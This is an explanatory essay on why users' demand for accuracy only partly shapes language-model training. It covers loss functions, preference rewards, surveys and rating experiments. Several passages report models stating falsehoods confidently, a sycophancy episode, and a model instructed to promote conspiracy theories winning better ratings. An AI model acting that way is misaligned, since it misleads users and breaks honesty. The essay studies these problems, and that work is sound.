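# Why users' stated demand for accuracy does not fully reach the training of language models

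## How language models are trained and where a wish for accuracy could enter

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is untrue. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong.

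Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a language model to improve a score. Users' demand for accuracy changes the result only if a developer builds it into that score, the text the model learns from, or the tests used to decide which model goes on sale. Developers train in several stages, and the score changes from one stage to the next.

### Two meanings of accuracy

A user who asks for accuracy wants what the model says to be true. Developers usually mean something narrower called *benchmark accuracy*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and benchmark accuracy is the share of all those questions that the model answers correctly.

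The two meanings differ because a model can also *abstain*, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 15. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%. Its *error rate*, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 25%. Somebody worried about falsehoods cares mostly about the error rate, while most public rankings show accuracy. Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI reports that two of its own models differed by two percentage points in accuracy on a test of factual questions but had error rates of 26% and 75%.

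Users want more than a low error rate. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out in their MIT lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, that a model which answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, but such a model is useless. It is more sensible to want a model that answers when it has good grounds and signals doubt when it does not. This requires *calibration*, which means that the model's confidence matches how often it is correct: of the claims it holds with 70% confidence, about 70% are true. A well-calibrated model may still be wrong often, but users can judge from its stated confidence when to check.

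### Predicting the next word

The first stage, pretraining, takes up most of the text. For one recent open model, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 7.1 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model reads a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and then receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Kalai and colleagues write the penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, as

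L = E[ −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where xᵢ is the token at position i and E is the average over the training text. If the model gave the real next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If the model gave it 1%, the token adds 4.6. Training nudges the model's internal numbers so that the total falls.

The formula does not measure truth. As OpenAI notes, pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model trains only on examples of fluent language. If the text contains a false sentence, giving that sentence a higher probability lowers the loss, just as it would for a true one.

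Models still learn many facts from predicting text, because much of what people write is true and knowing the facts improves the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then moves on to state governors, a deadline in a gambling law and the start of an encyclopedia entry on the year 2009. It produces both the correct name and the unrelated text because they are likely continuations.

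Developers can favor reliable material at this stage by choosing the training text. Many now add a shorter phase, called mid-training, on selected data. Instella-MoE's used about 100 billion tokens weighted toward science and reasoning. Selecting data changes the text the model is trained on but not the training objective. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training of OLMo 2, a small open model, lists cross-entropy as the main objective for mid-training too.

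Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. If asked for the capital of France, it may well reply with a list of further questions about capitals.

### Imitating example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to answer users by showing it conversations in which an assistant replies well. The loss is the same next-token loss as before, but computed only on the assistant's words.

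Most developers later built on the pattern set by InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts. Collections of examples have since grown, and their sources have changed. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, which Lambert describes as primarily synthetic, meaning that they came from other language models.

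Whoever writes or filters the examples at this stage may check them for truth, but the training calculation itself measures how closely the model's output resembles them. A wrong date in an example answer makes the model more likely to give that date, and an example that ends in "I don't know" makes it more likely to say that. Developers could therefore teach the model to abstain, but the right time to say "I don't know" depends on what that particular model has absorbed, which the writer of the example cannot see.

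### Comparing answers

Imitation requires somebody to write a good answer. Judging between two answers is easier, and it also works where no correct answer exists. Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one, but neither is correct in the way that an answer naming a president can be. So in the next stage, raters read several answers to the same prompt and record which they like better. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for 33,000 prompts. Each ranking of nine answers yields 36 *preference comparisons*.

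Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a single score that predicts those choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Equivalently, r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A over B.

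Suppose raters compare two answers to a medical question, "It is a viral infection" and "It is probably a viral infection". The second contains a *hedge*, a word that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. If raters choose the unhedged answer 60% of the time, the scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model learns only this difference from the comparison. A 60% preference produces the same difference whether the infection is viral or bacterial, and whether the raters looked the answer up or just liked its tone.

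Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a preference label "is not a direct measurement of output quality". Lambert adds that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater only preferred it to the alternatives on the screen, all of which may have been wrong.

Raters can still make the scores reflect truth if they notice errors and care about them. Experiments have to show how far they do, but their instructions also matter. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to consider truthfulness as something the user implicitly wants. When the criteria conflicted, however, the labels used for training put helpfulness to the user first. Labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations of the finished model, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues wrote.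 The prompts also put limited emphasis on accuracy. Of those used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing, while 15% were questions with answers to find, with or without a source text.

### Training on a reward

Once answers can be scored, reinforcement learning can raise the model's scores. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the training step makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

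Since the reward model is only an approximation, developers usually keep the language model close to where it started. They maximize the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted, where β is a number they choose. In the viral infection example, suppose the model begins by writing the hedged and unhedged answers equally often, and training reaches the optimum. Training then multiplies the odds of the unhedged answer by exp(0.41/β). With β at 1, the model writes the unhedged answer 60% of the time, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time. Real training is more complicated than a choice between two sentences, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become nearly uniform behavior in the model.

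None of this means that preference training makes models less truthful overall. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the base model it was built from. GPT-3 had gone through neither imitation nor preference training, so the comparison does not separate their effects, but together they made the model more accurate on these tasks.

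Since late 2024, a growing share of training has used a different kind of reward, the *verifiable reward*, which comes from an automatic check. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can extract the final number from its answer and compare it with 77. For computer code, the check is to run the code on test cases. This is the only score in the training sequence that measures correctness directly, without relying on a reader's preferences, and developers have spent heavily on it. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in early 2025, used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning, about 5% of the time used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that the scale has grown dramatically since.

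This method serves the user's wish for accuracy only in part, for two reasons. First, the check needs a known answer or a test, which is widely available in mathematics and programming but not for most everyday questions. Second, in the basic version that Lambert describes, the reward is positive for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so "I don't know" earns the same reward as a confident error.

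Commercial developers combine these signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which Willison (2025) linked to on 2 May 2025, OpenAI says that it sets rewards by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The company also says that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. An answer that scores slightly lower on one signal can make up the difference on another. Without knowing the weights, an outsider cannot tell how much reward the model loses by giving a true but unwelcome answer.

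### Choosing which model to release

Developers produce many candidate models, and the tests they use to choose among them act as another training signal, a slow one that works through people's decisions. Lambert describes how laboratories pick a few benchmarks and repeatedly improve their models against them. They also ask people to compare answers, and sometimes serve two versions to real users to see which does better.

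The second practice brings preference back in, as in the imitation stage of InstructGPT's training, an early example. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the example answers for 16 passes, even though its fit to held-out examples began to worsen after the first. They did so because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and the raters' preference for the model's answers. They then chose which version to keep by its reward-model score.

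The first practice does involve truth, since a benchmark answer is right or wrong. But most benchmarks report only the share of questions answered correctly, so abstentions count as failures. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this inadvertently rewards unwarranted guessing. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight any company gives to error rates when it makes the decision. Some companies measure them, as OpenAI's published figures show, but many of the laboratories' internal tests are private.

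Open models make the earlier stages easier to inspect. The Instella-MoE release includes the model's weights from every major stage of training, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that also includes the data. Researchers can therefore ask one model the same questions before and after each stage, which could help show where the demand for accuracy is lost and how much of it remains in the model that people use.

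## What users say they want in surveys and interviews

Chatbot users often complain about wrong answers, and they probably mean it, but it is much harder to tell what they would give up to get fewer of them.

### What Claude users told an AI interviewer

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by the model. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, reports the results from 80,508 people in 159 countries. Claude asked a fixed list of questions, with follow-ups based on each person's answers. It asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step toward that, and whether anyone could develop AI in ways contrary to their values. Classifiers built on Claude then labeled each transcript with one main hope and every concern the person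 had raised, an average of 2.3 concerns.

Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%. The category covers hallucinations, other inaccuracies, fake citations and the burden of checking. Jobs and the economy came next at 22.3%, then loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. These figures count mentions and don't measure how much each concern mattered to people. Anthropic notes that for many people unreliability was one of several concerns and not the main one. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

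In a separate coding, the classifiers looked for related benefits and harms anywhere in the interview, not just in the answers to a single question. By this count, 37% of people described unreliability as getting in the way of good decisions, while 22% described AI as helping them decide. Anthropic examined five such pairs, and this was the only one in which more people raised the harm than the benefit. Of those who described the harm, 79% had seen it themselves, or about 29% of everyone interviewed. One American researcher recalled answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of real help with decisions.

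Anthropic sorted respondents' hopes into nine categories, led by professional excellence (18.8%), personal transformation (13.7%) and life management (13.5%). None of the nine is accuracy itself. This is weak evidence that users are indifferent to accuracy, since someone who wants help with contracts presumably assumes the help will be correct. It does suggest that people want accuracy for the sake of something else, often saving time, which half of all respondents mentioned, more than any other benefit. One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax". A fast answer that needs checking may save no time, so accuracy and speed do not always conflict.

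A further 11.7% of people complained that AI is too restricted. Anthropic's examples are excessive safety measures and blocked legitimate uses, which differ from a model admitting that it does not know. But a user who wanted an answer may not notice the difference, so a developer that responded to complaints about unreliability by making its model say "I don't know" more often could well add to the complaints about restriction.

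Anthropic names two weaknesses in the study. The participants were active users who had already found AI worth using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before asking what might undermine them. Both probably made the answers more positive. The percentages describe people who chose to be interviewed by Claude about AI, and could be quite different for the general public.

### What representative polls add

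Polls also include people who do not use chatbots. For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (51%) said they do not use chatbots. Among these non-users, 45% gave distrust of the information's accuracy as a major reason, and another 30% gave it as a minor one. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%) were more common major reasons.

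None of the published questions was about whether users trust the answers. The closest was about being informed, and 58% of users said that chatbots help how informed they are, while 10% said that chatbots hurt it. Users also rely on chatbots for facts, with 86% using them to search for information and 42% to get medical advice. Users who say they are better informed probably don't think the answers are mostly false, but they would also feel informed if they had picked up a false statement without noticing.

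The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, asked about trust, but only for news. Its annual report on digital news (Reuters Institute, 2026) used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), reports that trust in news from chatbots was 20% overall, 44% among users and 17% among non-users. The gap between users and non-users could arise because trust leads people to start using chatbots, because use builds trust, or both. The most common reasons people gave for turning to chatbots for news were wanting more depth or explanation (42%) and speed (39%).

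Respondents who say they trust AI answers may also have qualities other than accuracy in mind. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), people explained their trust in AI search answers partly by the answers' speed and convenience. Neither makes an answer more likely to be true, so some respondents may have been reporting satisfaction.

More specifically, users say they want to be told when a chatbot is unsure, which is close to wanting calibration. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, report a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, although YouGov recruited the respondents. In the 30 days before the survey, 81% had received false or inaccurate answers, and most of these respondents said it happened "sometimes" or "rarely". The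 share who rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident rose with the stakes, from 42% for role-play and games to 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, 77% for legal matters and 79% for health advice.

The same people were less demanding in practice. Almost all of them checked answers at least sometimes, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking. Users may still want a chatbot to flag uncertainty unprompted, since they may not think to ask or may not believe the reply. But the survey did not require respondents to weigh trade-offs. They rated each topic separately and could call all of them important, and the question did not mention that a warning might lengthen an answer or replace it.

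### Why people keep using chatbots that make mistakes

In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, interviewed 53 people who follow the news and use chatbots at least weekly, 27 in the United States and 26 in India. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, participants shared their screens during hour-long video interviews, so interviewers could watch what they did as well as ask about mistakes. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that well over half said a chatbot had given them wrong information at least once, though few could describe a particular occasion. Nobody called it a deal breaker. When participants caught an error, they gently chided the chatbot and asked again, but they were not as patient with news outlets.

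Interviewees kept using chatbots because they liked the speed, the short bullet points under clear headings, the absence of advertisements, and an upbeat tone that never made them feel stupid. The layout of an answer seemed to matter to them as much as its content. One interviewee in India got a five-day Dubai itinerary in under 20 seconds and estimated that planning it by hand would have taken four to five hours. An American called chatbots "an 80/20 source", meaning that they provide most of the information for a fraction of the effort, but added that users have to be careful with them.

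The interviewees mostly checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it clashed with what they already believed. Checking only surprising answers misses errors that fit the reader's assumptions. Links did not help much, because most interviewees took the presence of sources as a sign of accuracy and seldom opened them. One interviewee's reason for not checking was that "you can always double check if you want to".

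All 20 people in a study by Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, a researcher there, previewed the findings at a panel described in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). He said they "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but find the trade-off worthwhile for most of what they do. They still went to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories.

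The interviews give only limited support to the idea that people prefer convenience to accuracy. CNTI recruited only weekly users, so its sample excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots because of their errors, and Pew's figures suggest that distrust keeps many people away. The GAIN participants also described AI as less biased than publishers and better at giving comprehensive information, so some of them may not have thought they were sacrificing quality. And they were comparing chatbots with news sites full of advertisements and paywalls, not with a slower chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

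The samples are also too small to generalize from, as CJR points out. The interviewees' habits may not be typical, either. Comparing two chatbots' answers seemed to be the most common way of checking them among CNTI's interviewees, but it was one of the least common in the larger survey by Warren and colleagues.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish *stated preference*, what people say they want, from *revealed preference*, what their choices imply they want. Surveys and interviews mainly collect stated preferences, and they provide fairly strong evidence that people want accuracy in general. When Anthropic asked people about their concerns without mentioning accuracy, more people raised unreliability than any other concern, and most of those who described its harm to decisions had experienced it. Polls with fixed questions found similar worries among people who do not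 use chatbots.

Measuring how strongly people want accuracy requires finding out what they would give up for it. Suppose one chatbot answers in five seconds and gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, while another takes a minute and gets 5 wrong. A person who tells a pollster that accuracy is very important could sensibly choose either. If she uses the fast one for recipes and the slow one for drug doses, her choices begin to show how long she will wait to avoid an error in each case. Researchers could run the same test with completeness or friendliness in place of speed. The surveys described here did not ask people to make such choices, so a figure like 26.7% does not show how much of any other quality people would give up for accuracy.

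Choices are also an imperfect guide to what people want, because people can choose only on the basis of what they notice. In the example the user knows both error rates. In ordinary use she sees an answer's speed, layout and tone immediately, but learns that it is false only if she checks or already knows better. CNTI's interviewees rarely checked, and the interviewers saw people spot outdated information only on subjects they already followed closely. Someone may therefore want accuracy a great deal and still keep using an inaccurate chatbot because she doesn't notice most of its errors. To tell whether users care little about accuracy or can't detect errors, researchers need experiments with answers whose correctness they know. Users' votes and ratings record far more choices, but researchers usually don't know which of those answers are correct.

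People can misreport even their own behavior. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only about 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users say they click through regularly. The people CNTI watched mostly did not click through. The samples differ, which may explain some of the gap, but the institute warns that people misremember and tend to give answers that sound good.

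### From a survey answer to a training signal

A developer could not train a model directly on a survey, even one that measured exactly how much accuracy people want, because the results would not refer to any particular answer. Preference training requires comparisons between answers, and a person who tells Anthropic that she worries about hallucinations has not made one. Raising the score of every answer by the same amount to reflect her wish would have no effect, since only differences between scores matter. Her wish affects training only when someone works out which of two particular answers is more accurate. That requires knowledge of the subject, such as an illness or a court case, which opinion surveys do not contain.

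Surveys can still influence the people who decide how models are trained. A developer that reads them might tell its raters to look up facts, add a test that counts errors, or have its model give warnings more readily when answering questions about health than about recipes. Anthropic says that its interviews inform how it builds Claude and reinforced the importance of work already under way. It sets out specific plans on users' wellbeing, projects with scientists and nonprofits, and the economic effects of AI, but none on unreliability, which was the most common concern. Anthropic may well be working on unreliability elsewhere, but the interviews do not show how much users' answers changed the training.

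A developer would also have to resolve conflicts between users' concerns that the percentages don't resolve. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a drug, and the model has an answer that is 70% likely to be right. It could state the dose plainly, give it with a warning, or decline and suggest a pharmacist. People worried about unreliability might want the warning or the refusal, while people who find AI too restricted might want the dose. Some people have both concerns, since Anthropic allowed each person several. Whoever writes the raters' instructions or sets the reward has to choose among these responses on users' behalf.

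## What people reward when they judge answers in experiments

Unlike surveys, experiments in which researchers write the answers themselves or check them carefully can measure whether people favor a true answer over a false one without being told which is which. On average, people rate true answers higher, but an appealing style can make up for an error, and a cautious tone can make readers suspect errors that are not there.

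### A fluent wrong answer against a curt right one

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied how fluently a chatbot wrote and, separately, whether its answers contained hallucinations. Most participants missed the errors, even though they had passed a quiz on the subject. Radboud's research page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

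The errors may have mattered despite the tie. If nobody had noticed them and everybody had liked the fluent prose, the fluent chatbot should have come out ahead. Either neither quality mattered much, or the fluency helped the chatbot about as much as the errors hurt it. The university credits the fluent language, which suggests the second explanation. Perhaps the minority who caught the errors marked the chatbot down heavily, while the rest enjoyed the writing.

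People might reward a wrong answer for at least three reasons. They may not notice the error. They may notice it but care more about something else, such as clarity or speed. Or they may take a confident manner as a sign that the writer knows the subject. A developer would need a different remedy for each.

A small calculation helps to keep them apart. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer that contains a hedge with a wrong answer stated confidently. Let q be the chance that she notices the error, d the chance that she picks the correct answer if she has noticed, and s the chance that she picks it if she hasn't. Then

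P(correct answer chosen) = q × d + (1 − q) × s

Let q be the share of raters who notice the error in a false answer, d the share of those raters who prefer the correct answer, and s the share of the other raters who prefer it. If errors are hard to see, q is low. If raters forgive the errors they see, d is low. If they trust a confident tone, s is below one half. In an example with invented figures, d is 0.9 and s is 0.4. When 30% of raters notice the error, the correct answer wins 55% of the comparisons. When 20% notice, the two answers tie. When only 10% notice, the correct answer wins 45%, and a reward model trained on those comparisons will give the false answer the higher score, even though 90% of the raters who notice the error reject it.

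### Whether readers notice errors

Untrained readers notice errors when they are plain enough. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested 419 people in the United States on general questions, such as what color the sun is when seen from space. They had ChatGPT write a true, a slightly false and a grossly false answer to each question. For the sun's color, the true answer was white, the slightly false one was pale violet, and the grossly false one was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, all to different questions.

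Participants rated the true answers 3.98 on average, the slightly false ones 3.29 and the grossly false ones 2.56, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). They could also click buttons to like, dislike or share an answer. Nahar and colleagues offered these buttons before asking about accuracy, because a question about accuracy can change what people click. Likes fell and dislikes rose as the answers became less accurate. Whether an answer was true, slightly false or grossly false accounted for 59% of the variation in accuracy ratings left over by the other factors in the analysis, 44% in likes and 46% in dislikes, but only 2% in shares. The effects on accuracy ratings, likes and dislikes are large, and they count against the idea that people reward style alone. Likes and dislikes are close to the feedback that developers collect from users.

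However, the errors were easier to catch than many real ones because Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics and the grossly false answers sounded sensational. A made-up dissertation title gives readers no such clue. The slightly false answers still scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant leaned toward accepting them.

Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning lowered the average rating of slightly false answers by only 0.16 points and of grossly false ones by only 0.26, and did not change the rating of true answers. Since the warning did not identify which answers were wrong, some participants must have spotted errors they would otherwise have missed. This suggests that people miss some errors through inattention rather than lack of knowledge.

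In a Penn State study, people found false health information, some of it far-fetched, more credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style. McVerry (2026) describes the study in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list, and it replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) reported an effect in the same direction in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*.

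Because the Penn State assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of whatever they read. If the style raises trust in true and false answers equally, it favors a false answer in training only when the true answer it is compared with is less conversational. Developers could in principle remove that advantage by giving all the answers they compare the same style.

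Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the reply. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it before going on, some could click if they wanted to, and some had no such tool. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who saw only the icon.

This part of the experiment helps test whether unseen errors are to blame. The reply and its style stayed the same, and only the reader's knowledge about it changed. People trusted it less once they learned that the evidence did not support the claim, as they would if accuracy mattered to them. Those who chose to click the button may already have been suspicious, but those who had to click it did not select themselves in this way. McVerry does not report results for the two groups separately or the size of any effect,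 so the result shows little more than the direction of the change.

### How much an error costs in an overall score

In a preference comparison, people pick the answer they think is better, which may not be the more accurate one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, two of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, studied what goes into such judgments. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of paid online workers marked each text for ten types of error, including factual errors. A separate group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

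Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information given in the request also lowered it, but much less. Preference data may therefore be a poor way to teach a model to abstain, since raters may well see "I don't know" as a refusal and penalize it more than a falsehood. However, most of the tasks were writing tasks, in which a model has little reason to decline. Raters might penalize "I don't know" less when the question is about an obscure date.

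The design can't show whether the raters saw the factual errors and didn't mind them. The people who scored quality were a different group from those who looked for errors. They were not told to look for errors, and may have missed most of the ones the other group found. Even the people looking for errors agreed less about factual errors than about refusals. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, workers who marked the same texts reached 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Noisy labels tend to weaken any link that a regression can find, so some of the low weight on factual errors probably reflects how hard they are to spot.

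None of these experiments directly tests whether people forgive errors, which would require pointing out an error and then asking readers which answer they prefer. The nearest evidence comes from the Penn State participants who clicked to verify and from the dislikes Nahar and colleagues counted. Both suggest that readers who notice an error think less of the answer.

Even when raters score truth separately, their other judgments of a text affect that score. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. These texts deserved low marks for relevance, but the mismatch did not make them less factual, and the instructions told workers to judge facts in absolute terms. The workers still marked these texts as containing more factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an impression of the whole text first and then find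 faults to match.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators separate criteria for judging several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to distinguish correctness from relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues, so they accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

A model can also earn better ratings by arguing for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed with a language model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. The model moved beliefs substantially in both directions. Compared with people who heard arguments against the theory, people who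 heard arguments for it rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

Those ratings would mislead a developer who used them as a reward. They don't show that people prefer falsehood, since participants who were unsure about a theory were poorly placed to check the claims made for it. A model that builds on a person's suspicion may also be more pleasant to talk to than one that argues against it. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations against a conspiracy greatly improved the posts, while the conversations in favor had little effect, so people may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they reward. Telling the model to provide only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

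Who reads an answer can matter more to its perceived credibility than how it is written. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and then judge how credible its answers were. The best predictors of credibility were the readers' characteristics, such as whether they accepted the scientific consensus, how much attention they paid to climate change and how familiar they were with ChatGPT. Positive tone and rich wording were associated with higher credibility only after Wang controlled for these characteristics. But when a developer pools the choices of many raters, their differences partly cancel out, while a preference for a certain tone that most raters share remains, even if it is slight in each person.

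### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment on tone. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively, and made other versions in simple or complex language. One group of workers scored the quality of the 1,500 resulting texts, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was.

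Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality, where 1 is the maximum, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation alone is little evidence of causation, because people may see an answer as assertive just because it is good. The texts written under the cautious instruction did receive the lowest quality ratings, but that instruction may have changed more than the tone.

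The three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their counts with the workers'. To keep the comparison fair, they left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of responses. The workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. In the cautious texts they reported more factual errors than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers had mistaken the hesitant tone for a sign of errors.

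This is better evidence than the correlation for the idea that people read confidence as knowledge, because the researchers set the tone themselves and asked the workers about errors rather than about what they liked. If people had only found hedged prose tiresome, they could have given it a low score for quality without claiming to see mistakes in it. The main weakness is that the "expert" counts came from the researchers, who knew what they were testing and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

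People can reasonably take each other's confidence as a sign of knowledge. A pharmacist who hesitates over a dose has probably noticed something she isn't sure of. Confidence is a less reliable sign in a language model whose tone depends on a hidden instruction, or on training that has rewarded a confident tone for its own sake. Hosking and colleagues found that, at a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than the other models they tested. Meta had trained it with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, which hints that such training rewards a confident tone, but the models differed in many other ways. A more direct test is to count hedges and boosters, the words that raise stated certainty, in the preference data.

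People do give some credit to answers that admit doubt. Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, reports an experiment by three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark, who gave 24 people 20 yes-or-no questions about music, health, geography and physics. A chatbot helped them with answers phrased in four ways: "I'm sure that", "I think maybe", "The system has found that" and "The system may have found that". Participants could also see Google's top search result.

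People thought the chatbot was more competent when it used confident wording, and they more often chose it as their main source. But some were put off when it sounded too sure, especially if it could not support its claims. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one participant said. Another said that the chatbot "felt honest" when it admitted to being unsure. The ratings partly support these comments. When the chatbot was uncertain, people rated its integrity higher if it spoke as "I" than if it spoke as "the system". But people who read the uncertain "I" answers were more likely to prefer Google than those who read the confident "system" answers.

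A sample of 24 participants is too small to establish any of these differences. They do suggest that a reader can find a hedged answer more honest and still rely on it less. Both reactions are sensible, because a warning is meant to make the reader look elsewhere when the answer is shaky. But a preference comparison records only one overall choice. If the rater picks the answer she would rather use, the comparison doesn't record that she found the other one more honest.

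Preference data can teach a model calibration only if raters prefer a hedge such as "It is probably a viral infection" when the evidence is thin and the plain statement when it is strong. A rater who can't tell the two cases apart will react to "probably" the same way in both. If she dislikes it on balance, her choices will train the model to hedge less everywhere, including where it is most likely to be wrong. An experiment could test this by crossing hedged and confident wording with right and wrong answers and recording preferences in all four combinations, as the Radboud design does for fluency.

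### How closely participants resemble paid raters

Most of the people in these experiments were not doing the work of a rater at an AI company. The median participant in the study by Nahar and colleagues finished in 15 minutes and 50 seconds, which is less than a minute per answer even if the other questions took no time. Participants were paid $3.60. At Penn State, each person judged the reply to a single prompt. A company can hire people for months, train them, choose specialists and tell them to look things up. OpenAI told the labelers for InstructGPT to consider truthfulness, whereas the people who scored quality for Hosking and colleagues used whatever criteria they liked.

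Raters also compare several answers to the same prompt, which can help them notice errors. If one answer dates a treaty to 1648 and another to 1658, at least one is wrong, and a conscientious rater knows what to look up. Someone who sees only one answer doesn't get that clue. In the earlier calculation, comparison and training both raise q, and with those invented numbers, raising it from 10% to 30% was enough to make the correct answer win.

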